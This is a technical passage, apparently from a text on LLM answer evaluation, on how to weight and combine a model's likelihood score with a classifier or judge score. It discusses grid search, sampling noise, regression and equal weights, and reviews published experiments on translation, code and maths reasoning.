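A developer can train the likelihood itself to distinguish good answers from bad ones instead of adding two scores. *T5SCORE* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does this for translations and summaries. Its score is the mean log-probability of one text given another, such as a translation given a reference. By default, it averages the scores from both directions.

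They started with mT5, a multilingual language model, and trained it in two stages. The first stage made the model assign high probabilities to good translations and paraphrases, with no human ratings. The second stage used pairs of translations that people had rated. Write f for the mean log-probability, m for the human rating and γ for a constant:

loss = max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + γ · (m(better) − m(worse)))

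The loss is zero once the better translation scores higher than the worse one by a margin that grows with the difference in their ratings. In the planet example, with a margin of 0.2, the pair B (−0.80) and D (−0.50) has a loss of −0.50 + 0.80 + 0.2 = 0.5. Training would raise B's likelihood relative to D's until B was 0.2 ahead. The trained model gives one score, so there is no α to choose.

Qin and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of individual translations in 18 language pairs. For the version with 3.7 billion parameters, the second stage raised the average rank correlation from 0.333 to 0.360, which means the model put about 68% of pairs of translations in the same order as people did, up from 67%. COMET, a metric trained to predict the ratings directly, reached 0.354. On summaries, the models trained on translation ratings did worse than those trained without ratings.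 A sum would be easier to adapt there, because the developer can lower α without retraining anything.

LaMDA, a Google dialogue system with up to 137 billion parameters, uses one model to produce both replies and ratings but keeps the two outputs separate. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, fine-tuned the model on some examples where it had to write a reply to a conversation. Other examples contained a conversation, a reply and the name of a quality, such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and the model had to predict the rating, 1 or 0. The loss covered only the reply in the first kind of example and only the rating in the second. Rating a reply takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, so it only has to process a few more tokens.

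The system drops replies whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the others by

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A bland reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.0, and a livelier one with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 3.2. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the weight of 3 because it worked well on all their measures.

This formula doesn't include likelihood. Before the fine-tuning, the system had sampled 16 replies and ranked them by log-likelihood and length. Afterwards, likelihood affected only which replies the model generated. The ratings affected that too, because Thoppilan and colleagues used them to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of dialogue, then trained the model to write similar replies. The three qualities in the formula don't include factual correctness, which LaMDA handled separately by looking up claims with a search tool.

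### The Consensus Game

Jacob and colleagues, who doubted that poorly calibrated scores could be added meaningfully, adjust both scores until they largely agree. Their method needs no training. It treats the two ways of querying a language model as players in a game:

1. A coin toss selects "correct" or "incorrect".
2. The generator sees the result and picks an answer of that kind from a fixed list of candidates.
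3. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which way the coin fell.
4. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the players were rewarded only for agreeing, they could win every round with wrong answers. For example, when asked where Barack Obama was born, they could agree that "Nairobi" means correct and "Honolulu" means incorrect. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from its starting probabilities, which come from the language model.

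Those starting probabilities already include a correction. For the generator, the method compares an answer's probability after "Answer:" with its probability after "Incorrect Answer:". This resembles the earlier correction for rare answers, which also used a request for a wrong answer. For the discriminator, it rescales the verdicts across the candidates, which offsets a tendency to approve of everything. If the model gives two candidates a 0.9 and a 0.8 chance of being correct, the rescaled values are 0.61 and 0.41.

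The players then update their probabilities over 5,000 rounds, which takes about 0.2 seconds per question. Each update depends on the other player's average behaviour so far and on the player's own starting point. Write G₀(y) for the generator's starting probability of giving y as a correct answer, G(y) for its final one, q(y) for the discriminator's average probability that y is correct, and λ for the strength of the penalty. After many rounds, the update rule comes close to

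log G(y) = log G₀(y) + q(y) / (2λ) + constant

The result is again a weighted sum of a log-probability from one source and a plain probability from the other. Unlike in a fixed sum, q has moved towards the generator's probabilities during the game. Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so the weight on q is 5. The choice of λ therefore partly determines α.

The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that two LLaMA models from 2023 answered correctly. The "Product" column multiplies the uncorrected probabilities of the answer and of the verdict "correct". The next two columns use each player's starting probabilities, and the last column ranks answers by the discriminator's final probabilities.

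| Test and model size | Likelihood | Product | Generator at start | Discriminator at start | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science), 7 billion | 47.3 | 47.4 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE-High (reading), 13 billion | 47.9 | 48.4 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU (many subjects), 7 billion | 30.4 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless), 13 billion | 60.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

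The game beat the plain product in all four rows, by 11 points on ARC-Challenge and 14 on RACE-High. But on these two tests, the generator's starting probabilities were already 9 and 10 points better than the product, so most of the improvement came from the correction, which is applied before the game starts.

On HHH, the game scored 8 points lower than the discriminator alone. Using different penalties for the two players raised its score to 70.6%, so its performance depends on tuning. On grade-school maths, where each model sampled 20 solutions per problem, the game matched or slightly beat a simple majority vote. The larger model scored 23.0% with the game and 22.5% with the majority vote, a difference no bigger than the variation between runs.

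The experiments compare the game, which starts from corrected probabilities, with a product that uses uncorrected ones and fixed equal weights. Multiplying the two corrected starting scores, with a weight tuned on a development set, would have shown how much the game itself adds. Jacob and colleagues also used the same untuned model in both roles, so their results don't show whether the game would beat a weighted sum with a classifier trained on right and wrong answers.

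## Choosing the mixing weight

Once the developer has settled the form of both scores, one number is left to choose, the mixing weight α. The usual method is a grid search, which tries a range of values on labelled answers:

1. Fix everything else first: the judge model, the prompt template, the length normalisation, and the form of the classifier term (p, log p or log-odds) with any standardising constants. The same α has a different effect under each of these choices.
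2. Compute both scores once for every answer in the development set.
3. Combine them with α = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. This takes only arithmetic, because neither model has to run again.
4. Plot the measure that matches the intended use, such as best-of-N accuracy for choosing among answers or AUROC for accepting and rejecting them.
5. Choose a value from the middle of a broad plateau, not a lone peak.
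6. Test that one value, once, on fresh questions.

The development questions must not come from the classifier's training data. A classifier separates correct from incorrect answers better on data it was trained on, so a search on that data would give the classifier too much weight. The grid of weights should also include 0 and 1, in case one score does better alone than in any mixture.

Suppose a search on 200 questions with four candidates each gives these invented results:

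| α | Best-of-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0 |
| 0.1 | 66.5 |
| 0.2 | 70.0 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 |
| 0.4 | 71.0 |
| 0.5 | 72.0 |
| 0.6 | 71.5 |
| 0.7 | 71.5 |
| 0.8 | 74.0 |
| 0.9 | 69.0 |
| 1 | 66.0 |

An α of 0.5 is a better choice than 0.8, even though the curve is highest at 0.8. Each question contributes to the curve over the range of α in which a right answer ranks first, which was about 0.07 to 0.84 for the planet question with log p. Questions whose candidates are all right or all wrong don't affect the curve's shape. A real peak at 0.8 would require many questions in which a right answer ranks first at 0.8 but not at 0.7 or 0.9, and there is rarely a reason to expect that.

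### Sampling noise

The lead of 0.8 over 0.5 is 2 points, or four questions out of 200. Suppose the two weights differ in whether they pick a right answer on just 12 questions, with 0.8 right on 8 of them and 0.5 right on 4. The standard error of the gap depends on those 12 questions:

standard error = √(8 + 4 − (8 − 4)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.017

The gap is therefore 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. Twelve coin tosses would split 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, a 2-point gap would be twice its standard error with about 600 questions.

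Picking the highest point also makes the result look too good. Even if all the weights were equally accurate in the long run, one would score highest on any particular 200 questions by chance. So the 74% is probably an overestimate, and only the fresh test set can give a fair figure.

A bootstrap shows how precisely the data determine α. The developer draws 200 questions at random from the development set, with repeats allowed, finds the best α for that sample, and does this a thousand times. If the best values range from 0.2 to 0.8, the second decimal place of α is not meaningful. The developer has to draw whole questions with all their answers, because answers to the same question are not independent.

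This noise matters less than it may seem, because the points on the plateau differ little by definition. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) studied a similar weighted sum in search engines, combining a score for word overlap with a score for similarity of meaning. It found that a handful of labelled queries was enough to choose a suitable α for a new domain. A search query comes with many documents to rank, so it probably carries more information about α than a question with four candidate answers. Still, the two results are compatible, since a small sample can be enough to find the plateau even though hundreds of questions may be too few to identify the best point on it.

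### When a second score helps

How much a combination can gain depends on how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the scores make the same mistakes. A simple model makes this exact. Define a score's separation d as the difference between its mean on right answers and its mean on wrong answers, divided by its standard deviation within each group. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores within each group. If both scores follow normal distributions, with the same standard deviations and the same ρ for right and wrong answers, the best weighted sum has a separation given by

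d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρ·d₁·d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If each score is divided by its within-group standard deviation, the best weights are proportional to d₁ − ρ·d₂ and d₂ − ρ·d₁. The AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than d/√2.

Suppose that the classifier has a separation of 1, which is an AUROC of 0.760, and the likelihood score has a separation of 0.5, which is an AUROC of 0.638:

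| Within-group correlation ρ | Best separation | AUROC | Likelihood weight for each unit of classifier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.31 | 0.822 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1.12 | 0.785 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.765 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.785 | −0.50 |

At ρ = 0.5, the best weight for the likelihood score is zero, even though that score alone does better than guessing. In general, the weaker score adds nothing to the combination when ρ equals the ratio of the two separations, d₂/d₁.

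Above that point, the best weight on the likelihood score is negative. This can happen if both scores rise with something unrelated to correctness, such as fluency. The likelihood score is then more useful as a measure of fluency than of correctness, and subtracting some of it removes part of the classifier's bias towards fluent answers. In the formula for S, a negative weight on L means an α above 1, which the usual grid doesn't include. If the curve is still rising at α = 1, it may be worth extending the grid a little, although a negative weight depends heavily on the correlation staying the same in new data.

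Studies in medicine and genetics show the same pattern. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* reports a simulation in which combining diagnostic measurements helped less as their correlation rose, and helped little once it reached about 0.7. The formula gives the same pattern for scores of equal strength. For example, two scores that each have a separation of 1 give a combined AUROC of 0.841 if ρ = 0, but only 0.778 if ρ = 0.7. Negative correlation helps for the reason given in the first row of the table. *Factors affecting the accuracy of a class prediction model* found that when two genes were both more active in one group, a negative correlation within the groups made the groups easier to separate.

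A developer should therefore compute the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. The correlation over all answers is misleading because two good scores both tend to be higher for right answers, which makes them correlate even if they are unrelated within each group. For example, with separations of 2, equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and ρ = 0, the overall correlation is 0.5.

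Research on detecting false answers from language models gives this account some support. *DECK* (2026) compared three families of scores, based on token probabilities, a judge's verdict and agreement between repeated answers. None was best on every combination of model and dataset, and the paper concludes that the gain from combining them depends on their disagreeing rather than on the highest individual AUROC. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) found that combining several measures based on the token probabilities of a single answer helped little. Those measures all come from the same numbers, so they are likely to share most of their mistakes.

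### Different measures favour different weights

The best α for choosing among answers may be wrong for accepting or rejecting them, mainly because of the shift c(x) described earlier, which adds the same bonus or penalty to every answer to a question.

Suppose that among answers to the same question, the likelihood and classifier scores each have a gap of 1 between right and wrong answers and a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent. With independent errors, the best weight for each score is proportional to its gap divided by its variance, so both scores get a weight of 1 and α is 0.5.

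If we pool the answers to many questions, the likelihood score may also shift from question to question, regardless of whether the answers are right. If this shift has a standard deviation of 2, the score's variance rises from 1 to 1 + 4 = 5, and its best weight falls to 0.2. The classifier's weight is still 1, so the best α is 1 / 1.2, or about 0.83. With the same scores and answers, best-of-N accuracy is highest at α = 0.5, while the pooled AUROC is highest at about 0.83.

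A classifier also scores higher on the pooled measure if it recognises hard questions. This ability helps in deciding which answers to withhold, but not in choosing among answers to the same question.

Even measures that all pool answers can disagree about which weights are best. If the scores fit the normal model above, the same weights are best at every threshold. Real scores often don't fit it, and the best weights then depend on how many wrong answers the grader may accept. For such cases, *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis* uses the partial AUC, which measures only a chosen part of the ROC curve, such as the part where false alarms are rare. For two markers, the paper finds the true best combination by searching a fine grid. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) offers the option to tune the weights either without reference to a threshold or together with the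 threshold. Tuning them together suits a grader that will use one fixed threshold.

If the aim is to match human ratings, the choice of weight also depends on the type of correlation used. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship fits a straight line, so a few extreme values of log p or log-odds can affect it strongly. Kendall correlation uses only the order of the answers, so it is less sensitive to such values.

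### Logistic regression

Regression can find the weights directly, without a grid. Write s for the classifier's log-odds. Logistic regression fits three numbers so that

log-odds of being correct = b₀ + b₁·L + b₂·s

Ranking by this sum is the same as ranking by S with α = b₂ / (b₁ + b₂) if b₁ and b₂ are both positive. For example, if b₀ = 1, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 0.5, then α is 0.2, and the four planet answers get probabilities of 0.62 for A, 0.57 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.33 for D. Both correct answers rank above both wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them on this one question.

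The regression's coefficients usually vary less from sample to sample than a weight tuned on best-of-N accuracy, because the regression uses every labelled answer and best-of-N accuracy depends only on whether the top answer is right. The regression also produces a probability that an answer is correct. But it is fitted to answers pooled across questions, so the resulting α is better suited to accepting or rejecting individual answers than to choosing among answers to the same question. For best-of-N selection, the developer can fit the regression to differences in score between right and wrong answers to the same question, which cancels both the constant b₀ and the shift c(x).

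Chauhan and colleagues tested four ways of combining scores: logistic regression, a weighted average with constrained weights, and two methods based on decision trees. They used four language models and nine datasets of factual questions, maths, code and long answers. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, but the gains were often small. On code, for instance, the AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.89 for one model and from 0.84 to 0.85 for another.

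They chose the single score using the test data, which made the comparison harder for the combinations. But the winning combination was also the best of four. They judged that logistic regression had the best overall balance of performance and stability.

On short answers, the weighted average often levelled off after 100 to 200 labelled examples. Logistic regression usually needed 200 to 300, and on some datasets it was still improving at 400 to 500. These methods combined many inputs, so combining two scores should take fewer labels. A weighted sum can be too simple. On one set of maths problems, the weighted average levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.90.

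The inputs should be raw scores rather than scores reduced to yes or no. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, which introduced Weaver, found that logistic regression was 2.9 to 6.4 points more accurate on five benchmarks when it used raw scores than when it used the same scores reduced to yes or no.

#### Falling back on one score

A regression trained on few labels can end up worse than the score it was meant to improve. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression designed to limit this risk. A language-model judge writes an explanation and a score, and the regression predicts the human score from the judge's score and a numerical representation of the explanation. The regression can in principle always match the original judge, because giving the explanation zero weight and the judge's score a weight of 1 reproduces the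 judge's score.

Their penalty on large weights pulls all the weights towards zero, including the weight on the judge's score. For a combined score, it may be better to penalise the distance between α and a sensible default, such as 1 for a classifier that already works well. With few labels, α would then stay near the default, but strong evidence could still move it. A simpler way to get similar protection is to choose α from a grid that includes 0 and 1. The best point on the grid can't do worse than either score alone on the development set, but it can on new questions.

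### Equal weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) argues that fitted weights are often unnecessary. One of his examples is predicting faculty ratings of 111 graduate students from their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Regression weights fitted on half of the students and tested on the others gave a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings. Standardising the three predictors and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new data. For two scores, that would be 30 to 40 labelled answers, preferably each to a different question.

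The normal model shows when equal weights are safe. After dividing each score by its within-group standard deviation, an equal sum has a separation of

(d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2ρ)

When the two scores have separations of 1 and 0.5 and are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their equally weighted sum has a separation of 1.06. The best weights give 1.12 and the stronger score alone gives 1, so equal weights keep about half of the gain. At ρ = 0.5, the equally weighted sum falls to 0.87, which is worse than the stronger score alone. Equal weights beat the stronger score only if the weaker score's separation is at least 41% of the stronger score's at ρ = 0, or 73% at ρ = 0.5.

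An experiment with two recent models came close to this break-even point. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia questions and recorded each model's stated confidence. They then averaged this figure, with equal weights, with the share of three further answers that agreed with the first. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude.

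The 95% intervals for both changes included zero, which isn't surprising with 99 questions and only eight or nine wrong answers per model. Agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude. Under the normal model, this means agreement separated right from wrong answers 42% and 53% as much as stated confidence did, so even with uncorrelated errors, adding the two scores with equal weight would have improved little on stated confidence alone. This estimate is rough because the agreement score can take only four values.

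#### Between equal and fitted weights

Some methods use labels to measure each score's performance separately, without estimating how the scores overlap. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) gives each of two search scores a weight equal to its share of their combined performance. If the scores' performance is 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The performance measure must be zero for a useless score. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score, so a useless score paired with one whose AUROC is 0.8 would get 38% of the weight. Subtracting 0.5 from both AUROCs before computing the weights fixes this.

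*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to build an evaluation from fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model proposes criteria, the system adds existing metrics that suit the task, and partial least squares regression combines their scores. The regression uses one component, so each standardised score gets a weight proportional to its correlation with the human ratings.

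Suppose two scores have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with the ratings and 0.5 with each other. Partial least squares weights them 2 to 1, while ordinary regression gives the second score no weight because it doesn't help predict the ratings once the first is known. Ordinary regression is right if all three correlations are accurate. But correlations estimated from 80 ratings may be inaccurate, and the partial least squares weights don't depend on the correlation between the two scores.

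*AutoMetrics* (Ryan and colleagues) performed well on average but unreliably on its smallest dataset, a set of 72 travel plans. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it reached a Kendall correlation of 0.334 with people's approval of product descriptions, compared with 0.161 for a single prompted judge. On the travel plans, it reached −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the single judge. With a different judge model, its travel-plan result was 0.365. The confidence intervals for the travel plans were wide, so even the sign of the GPT-4o-mini result is uncertain.

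### Few labels or none

Weaver and FUSE, which combine many verifiers, estimate each verifier's quality mainly from how often it agrees with the others. With 33 verifiers and labels for all the answers, Weaver chose up to 11.2 points more right answers using learned weights than using a plain average. When the weights were fitted on labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. This drop explains why Weaver was designed to need fewer labels, although fitting 33 weights from a handful of questions is much harder than fitting one α.

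The principle is easiest to see with verifiers that output +1 for right and −1 for wrong. If their verdicts are independent given whether the answer is actually right, the covariance between verifiers i and j is uᵢ·uⱼ, where u measures each verifier's quality.

Suppose the covariances between three verifiers are 0.30 (first and second), 0.24 (first and third) and 0.20 (second and third). Then

u₁² = 0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36

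So u₁ is 0.6, u₂ is 0.5 and u₃ is 0.4. If half of the answers are right, u is twice the verifier's accuracy minus 1, so the three accuracies are 80%, 75% and 70%. This method needs no labeled answers, but it assumes that most of the verifiers are better than guessing. Without that assumption, the signs of all three u values could be reversed.

With two verifiers, the only covariance is 0.30, which fits qualities of 0.6 and 0.5, but also 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.9 and 0.33. So FUSE can't set the weight between a likelihood score and a classifier. A third score, such as a prompted judge's verdict, would make the calculation possible, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the other two.

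Language-model verifiers often break that assumption. Weaver drops verifiers that nearly always give the same verdict, which also reduces the overlap between those that remain. In one test, this raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. FUSE, Lee and colleagues' method, adjusts the threshold that turns each score into a verdict until the verifiers' verdicts look as independent as possible. It then estimates the probability that each answer is right and fits a logistic regression to those estimates instead of to labels.

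Two of the FUSE experiments also show when a plain average is enough. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a right answer from 50 candidates:

| Method | IMO Shortlist (olympiad maths) | Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.3 | 52.1 |
| Equal weights | 63.8 | 51.4 |
| Logistic regression, labels for 5% of questions | 60.2 | 53.4 |
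| Weaver | 62.1 | 51.2 |
| FUSE | 63.8 | 54.3 |

On the olympiad problems, the verifiers were about equally good and their mistakes were nearly independent, so equal weights were close to ideal and learning the weights could only add noise. On Humanity's Last Exam, equal weights did slightly worse than choosing at random, but the differences were small, and even the best single verifier, chosen with hindsight, reached only 53.5%.

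### Scores that point the wrong way

Equal weights also assume that a higher value of each score means a better answer. Dawes relies on human experts to choose the predictors and to know whether each one is positively or negatively related to the outcome. For automatic scores, this assumption needs checking on labelled data.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong in *PoQ-Judge*, which aims to score the output of a network of many independent computers that run language models and earn rewards for quality. Their best judge was a small model trained to rate answers without seeing a reference answer. They measured quality by word overlap between each answer and a reference, and the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.747 with this measure on 300 test answers.

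Tian and colleagues then combined the judge with other scores, giving each a positive weight. A combination that needed no reference answers had a correlation of 0.645. Adding scores that used references lowered the correlation to 0.380, even though one of them had a correlation of 0.647 by itself. They attribute the drop to two of the added scores that correlated negatively with quality, one measuring how well the answer matched the question (−0.293) and the other how much the evaluators agreed (−0.209).

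The paper presents the combination's 0.645 as a success because it equals the best single score that uses a reference, but it is still well below the trained judge alone. This is probably because the combination also includes a score for relevance to the question, which had a correlation of −0.364 with quality.

Learning the weights from occasional reference answers cut the weights of the two harmful scores to 0.37 and 0.25 of their starting values and raised that of the best reference-based score to 4.7 times its own. Yet the average reward in the simulated network fell from 0.533 to 0.519. Here again, the tuning and the result used different measures, since the weights were tuned for true quality while the rewards depended on agreement with the other evaluators.

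Before combining a likelihood score with a classifier, the developer can take a few minutes to compute each score's AUROC or correlation with correctness on the development set, separately for each type of question. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 is a reason to find the cause or drop the score, rather than give it a small positive weight and rely on the other score to compensate.

### When to tune again

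A new judge model, a retrained classifier, a new way of dividing by length or even a harmless-looking change to the prompt can change the best α. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

If a new classifier differs from the old one only in the scale of its log-odds, α can be adjusted without new labels. If the new log-odds vary twice as much, halving the ratio α / (1 − α) restores the old balance, so an α of 0.4 becomes 0.25. Unlabelled answers are enough to measure the change in spread, but not to tell whether the new classifier is more accurate, which would be a reason to give it more weight.

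New kinds of question are a harder case. Chauhan and colleagues trained combinations on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field, such as a second set of maths problems. The combination still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, and in 13 it did as well as one trained on the new dataset.

Moving between fields can be riskier. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels either from all five or only from the GPQA science questions. With answers from the smaller of two models, Weaver's accuracy was 60.1% with labels from all five benchmarks and 58.4% with only GPQA labels. Equal weights reached 63.0% and 64.2% on the same two sets of test questions, so Weaver did worse than a plain average even with labels from every benchmark.

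Fitting a separate α for each type of question leaves less labelled data for each fit. A related test of Weaver split questions by difficulty and estimated the verifiers' quality separately for each group. Average accuracy fell from 85.8% with one group to 79.3% with five when the answers and verifiers came from the larger models, but splitting helped with the smaller models. A separate weight is worth using only if it does better than the shared one on held-out questions of that type.

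## What experiments show about combining the scores

The experiments closest to the formula for S each differ from it in one way. In one, the score predicts the quality of translations instead of the correctness of answers. In another, it applies to single steps of a solution, and in others, a model with no extra training judges correctness. In most of these experiments, the combined score does better than either score alone, but often only slightly.

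### Translations

Vassertail and Levy used the formula (1 − α) · L + α · log p with small translation models on four datasets. For each sentence, the translation model produced five candidates by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations and extends them token by token. The reranker predicted each candidate's BLEU score. It was trained with the cross-entropy loss of a yes/no classifier, except that the label could be any fraction from 0 to 1. Vassertail and Levy tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and chose the one with the highest BLEU score on a development set.

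The table gives BLEU scores on the test sets:

| Method | English to German | English to Arabic | English to Russian | Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (mean per token) | 28.23 | 14.56 | 17.92 | 33.48 |
| Trained reranker | 28.51 | 14.71 | 17.91 | 33.96 |
| Weighted sum | 28.69 | 14.75 | 18.09 | 34.06 |
| Best possible choice | 32.93 | 17.71 | 21.25 | 37.50 |

Ranking by the sum gave the best result on every dataset, but it beat the better single score by only 0.04 to 0.18 points. The last row shows the ceiling, which is the result if a reranker always picked the candidate with the highest true BLEU score. Switching from likelihood alone to the sum closed 5% to 14% of the gap to that ceiling.

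Vassertail and Levy give no confidence intervals, and a difference of 0.04 could easily be noise. The sum's first place on all four datasets is more convincing. If the three methods were equally good and the datasets independent, that would happen about once in 81 tries.

The reranker's design left it little to add to the translation model's score. It was a copy of that model with almost the same number of parameters, and it learned from the same source sentences, so the two scores probably share many mistakes. Other rerankers have achieved larger gains with bigger models or extra text. Vassertail and Levy suspect that the added size and text explain the larger gains, but they did not test this.

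The sum needed only a few generated translations per source sentence as training data to slightly outperform likelihood, while the reranker alone needed dozens. The trained score also improved the order of the whole list more than it improved the top choice. On the Romanian data, it correlated clearly better than likelihood with the true BLEU scores of a sentence's five candidates, but using it to choose a translation raised BLEU by only half a point.

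### Programs with and without their results

LEVER, which weights the two log-probabilities equally, did better on all four of its datasets than picking the most likely program that ran without crashing. But its verifier also uses each program's output, which the likelihood score is not based on.

Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, had a Code Llama model with 7 billion parameters write 2,000 programs for each problem in two Python benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They ranked the programs by average log-probability under Code Llama models of four sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models ranked the programs better. Even the smallest model, ranking its own programs, chose better ones than it wrote by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Adding LEVER's verifier did not improve the selection further on MBPP.

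The verifier was trained on programs paired with their results but received only the programs here, which weakens this result as evidence against combining the scores. A verifier trained on program text alone might have helped. The result still matters to developers who want to reuse a published classifier, because a classifier can stop being useful when part of its usual input is missing.

### Steps of a solution

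A classifier can also intervene while the model is still writing. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, applied a weighted sum to each step of a reasoned solution. The language model samples several possible next steps, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats until the model reaches an answer. The score of a step s is

(1 − β) · log P(s | question, earlier steps) + β · D(s)

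Here β has the same role as α, and D is the output of a trained discriminator with about 340 million parameters. Unlike a classifier score, D can be any number.

To train D without labelling steps by hand, they sampled roughly 100,000 wrong solutions for each task and aligned each one with a reference solution. At the first step where the two differed, they used the reference step as the right example and the sampled step as the wrong one, both preceded by the same earlier steps. They also tried making wrong steps by editing right ones, but this didn't help, because the edits were easy to spot and didn't resemble the model's real mistakes.

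Every correct step in this data comes from a reference and every wrong step from the model, so D could have lowered its loss by recognising the model's style. This is one reason, given earlier, to take both classes from one source. But a style detector would help little in choosing among steps that all come from the same model, so the results suggest that D also learned something about correctness.

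The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. The "Likelihood" column gives results from sampling the same kind of candidate steps with β set to 0. For the majority vote, FLAN-T5 wrote 40 complete solutions and LLaMA wrote 20, and the most common answer was used as the final answer.

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Likelihood | Weighted sum | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
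| FLAN-T5, SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 54.5 | 53.1 | 66.2 | 61.8 |
| FLAN-T5, MathQA-Gain (profit and loss) | 76.5 | 52.9 | 84.1 | 78.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, GSM8K | 12.9 | 12.5 | 16.2 | 20.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, SVAMP | 32.8 | 39.6 | 49.7 | 52.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, MultiArith (arithmetic) | 54.0 | 57.9 | 84.9 | 78.9 |

The sum beat likelihood alone in all six rows, by between 4 and 31 points. These gains are much larger than those in translation, but the 31 points on MathQA-Gain overstate the improvement because choosing sampled steps by likelihood did far worse there than greedy decoding. The sum beat greedy decoding there by 7.6 points.

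The evidence that a mixture beats the discriminator alone comes from development questions. Accuracy rose and then fell as Khalifa and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1, so the best mixture beat both ends of the range.

The choice of loss affected accuracy even more than the weight did. D's usual loss compares a correct step with an incorrect one and penalises D unless the correct step scores higher by a set margin. With this loss, accuracy on the GSM8K development questions was 38.2%. When Khalifa and colleagues instead used cross-entropy to train D to label each step correct or incorrect, and added the probability that the step was correct to the sum, accuracy was 16.8%.

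The kind of classifier score defined earlier probably works better than that result suggests. With β at 0, the formula uses only likelihood, which reached 27.5% accuracy on the test questions. A well-tuned β should therefore have kept accuracy near or above that level, which suggests that the β used didn't suit the new scale.

Complete solutions were harder to classify. A verifier that scored whole solutions got 20.5% on GSM8K with FLAN-T5, below greedy decoding. Khalifa and colleagues blame the training labels, which marked a solution correct whenever its final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was invalid. Using only reference solutions as correct examples improved the verifier, but it still did worse than the majority vote.

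The discriminator partly transferred between tasks. On SVAMP, a discriminator trained on GSM8K did 8% worse, in relative terms, than one trained on SVAMP. On MultiArith, it did 7% worse than one trained on MultiArith. A discriminator trained on SVAMP did 26.6% worse on MultiArith, perhaps because SVAMP had only 432 training questions and they needed simpler reasoning.

### Verdicts from an untuned model

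Some systems prompt a model to judge correctness instead of fine-tuning one to do it. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) used the same model to write and judge each step of a solution. The judging prompt contained worked examples and a multiple-choice question, and the score was the probability of the option meaning "correct". For maths, the model was OpenAI's Codex (no longer available), which wrote its solutions as short Python programs.

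Their search takes the square root of the step's probability and of the verdict's probability, then multiplies the two. This corresponds to α = 0.5 with log p as the classifier term. They used the same weight for every dataset and found that it didn't strongly affect how well the method separated right from wrong solutions.

On GSM8K, ordinary decoding without a search reached 72.0% accuracy. Searching by likelihood alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points to 77.1%, and adding the verdict raised it another 3.1 points to 80.2%. Searching by the verdict alone reached 74.5%. The paper's main formula attaches the weight to the opposite score from its later analysis, but it is clear from the analysis which score produced which result.

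With 1,319 questions, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The verdict probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

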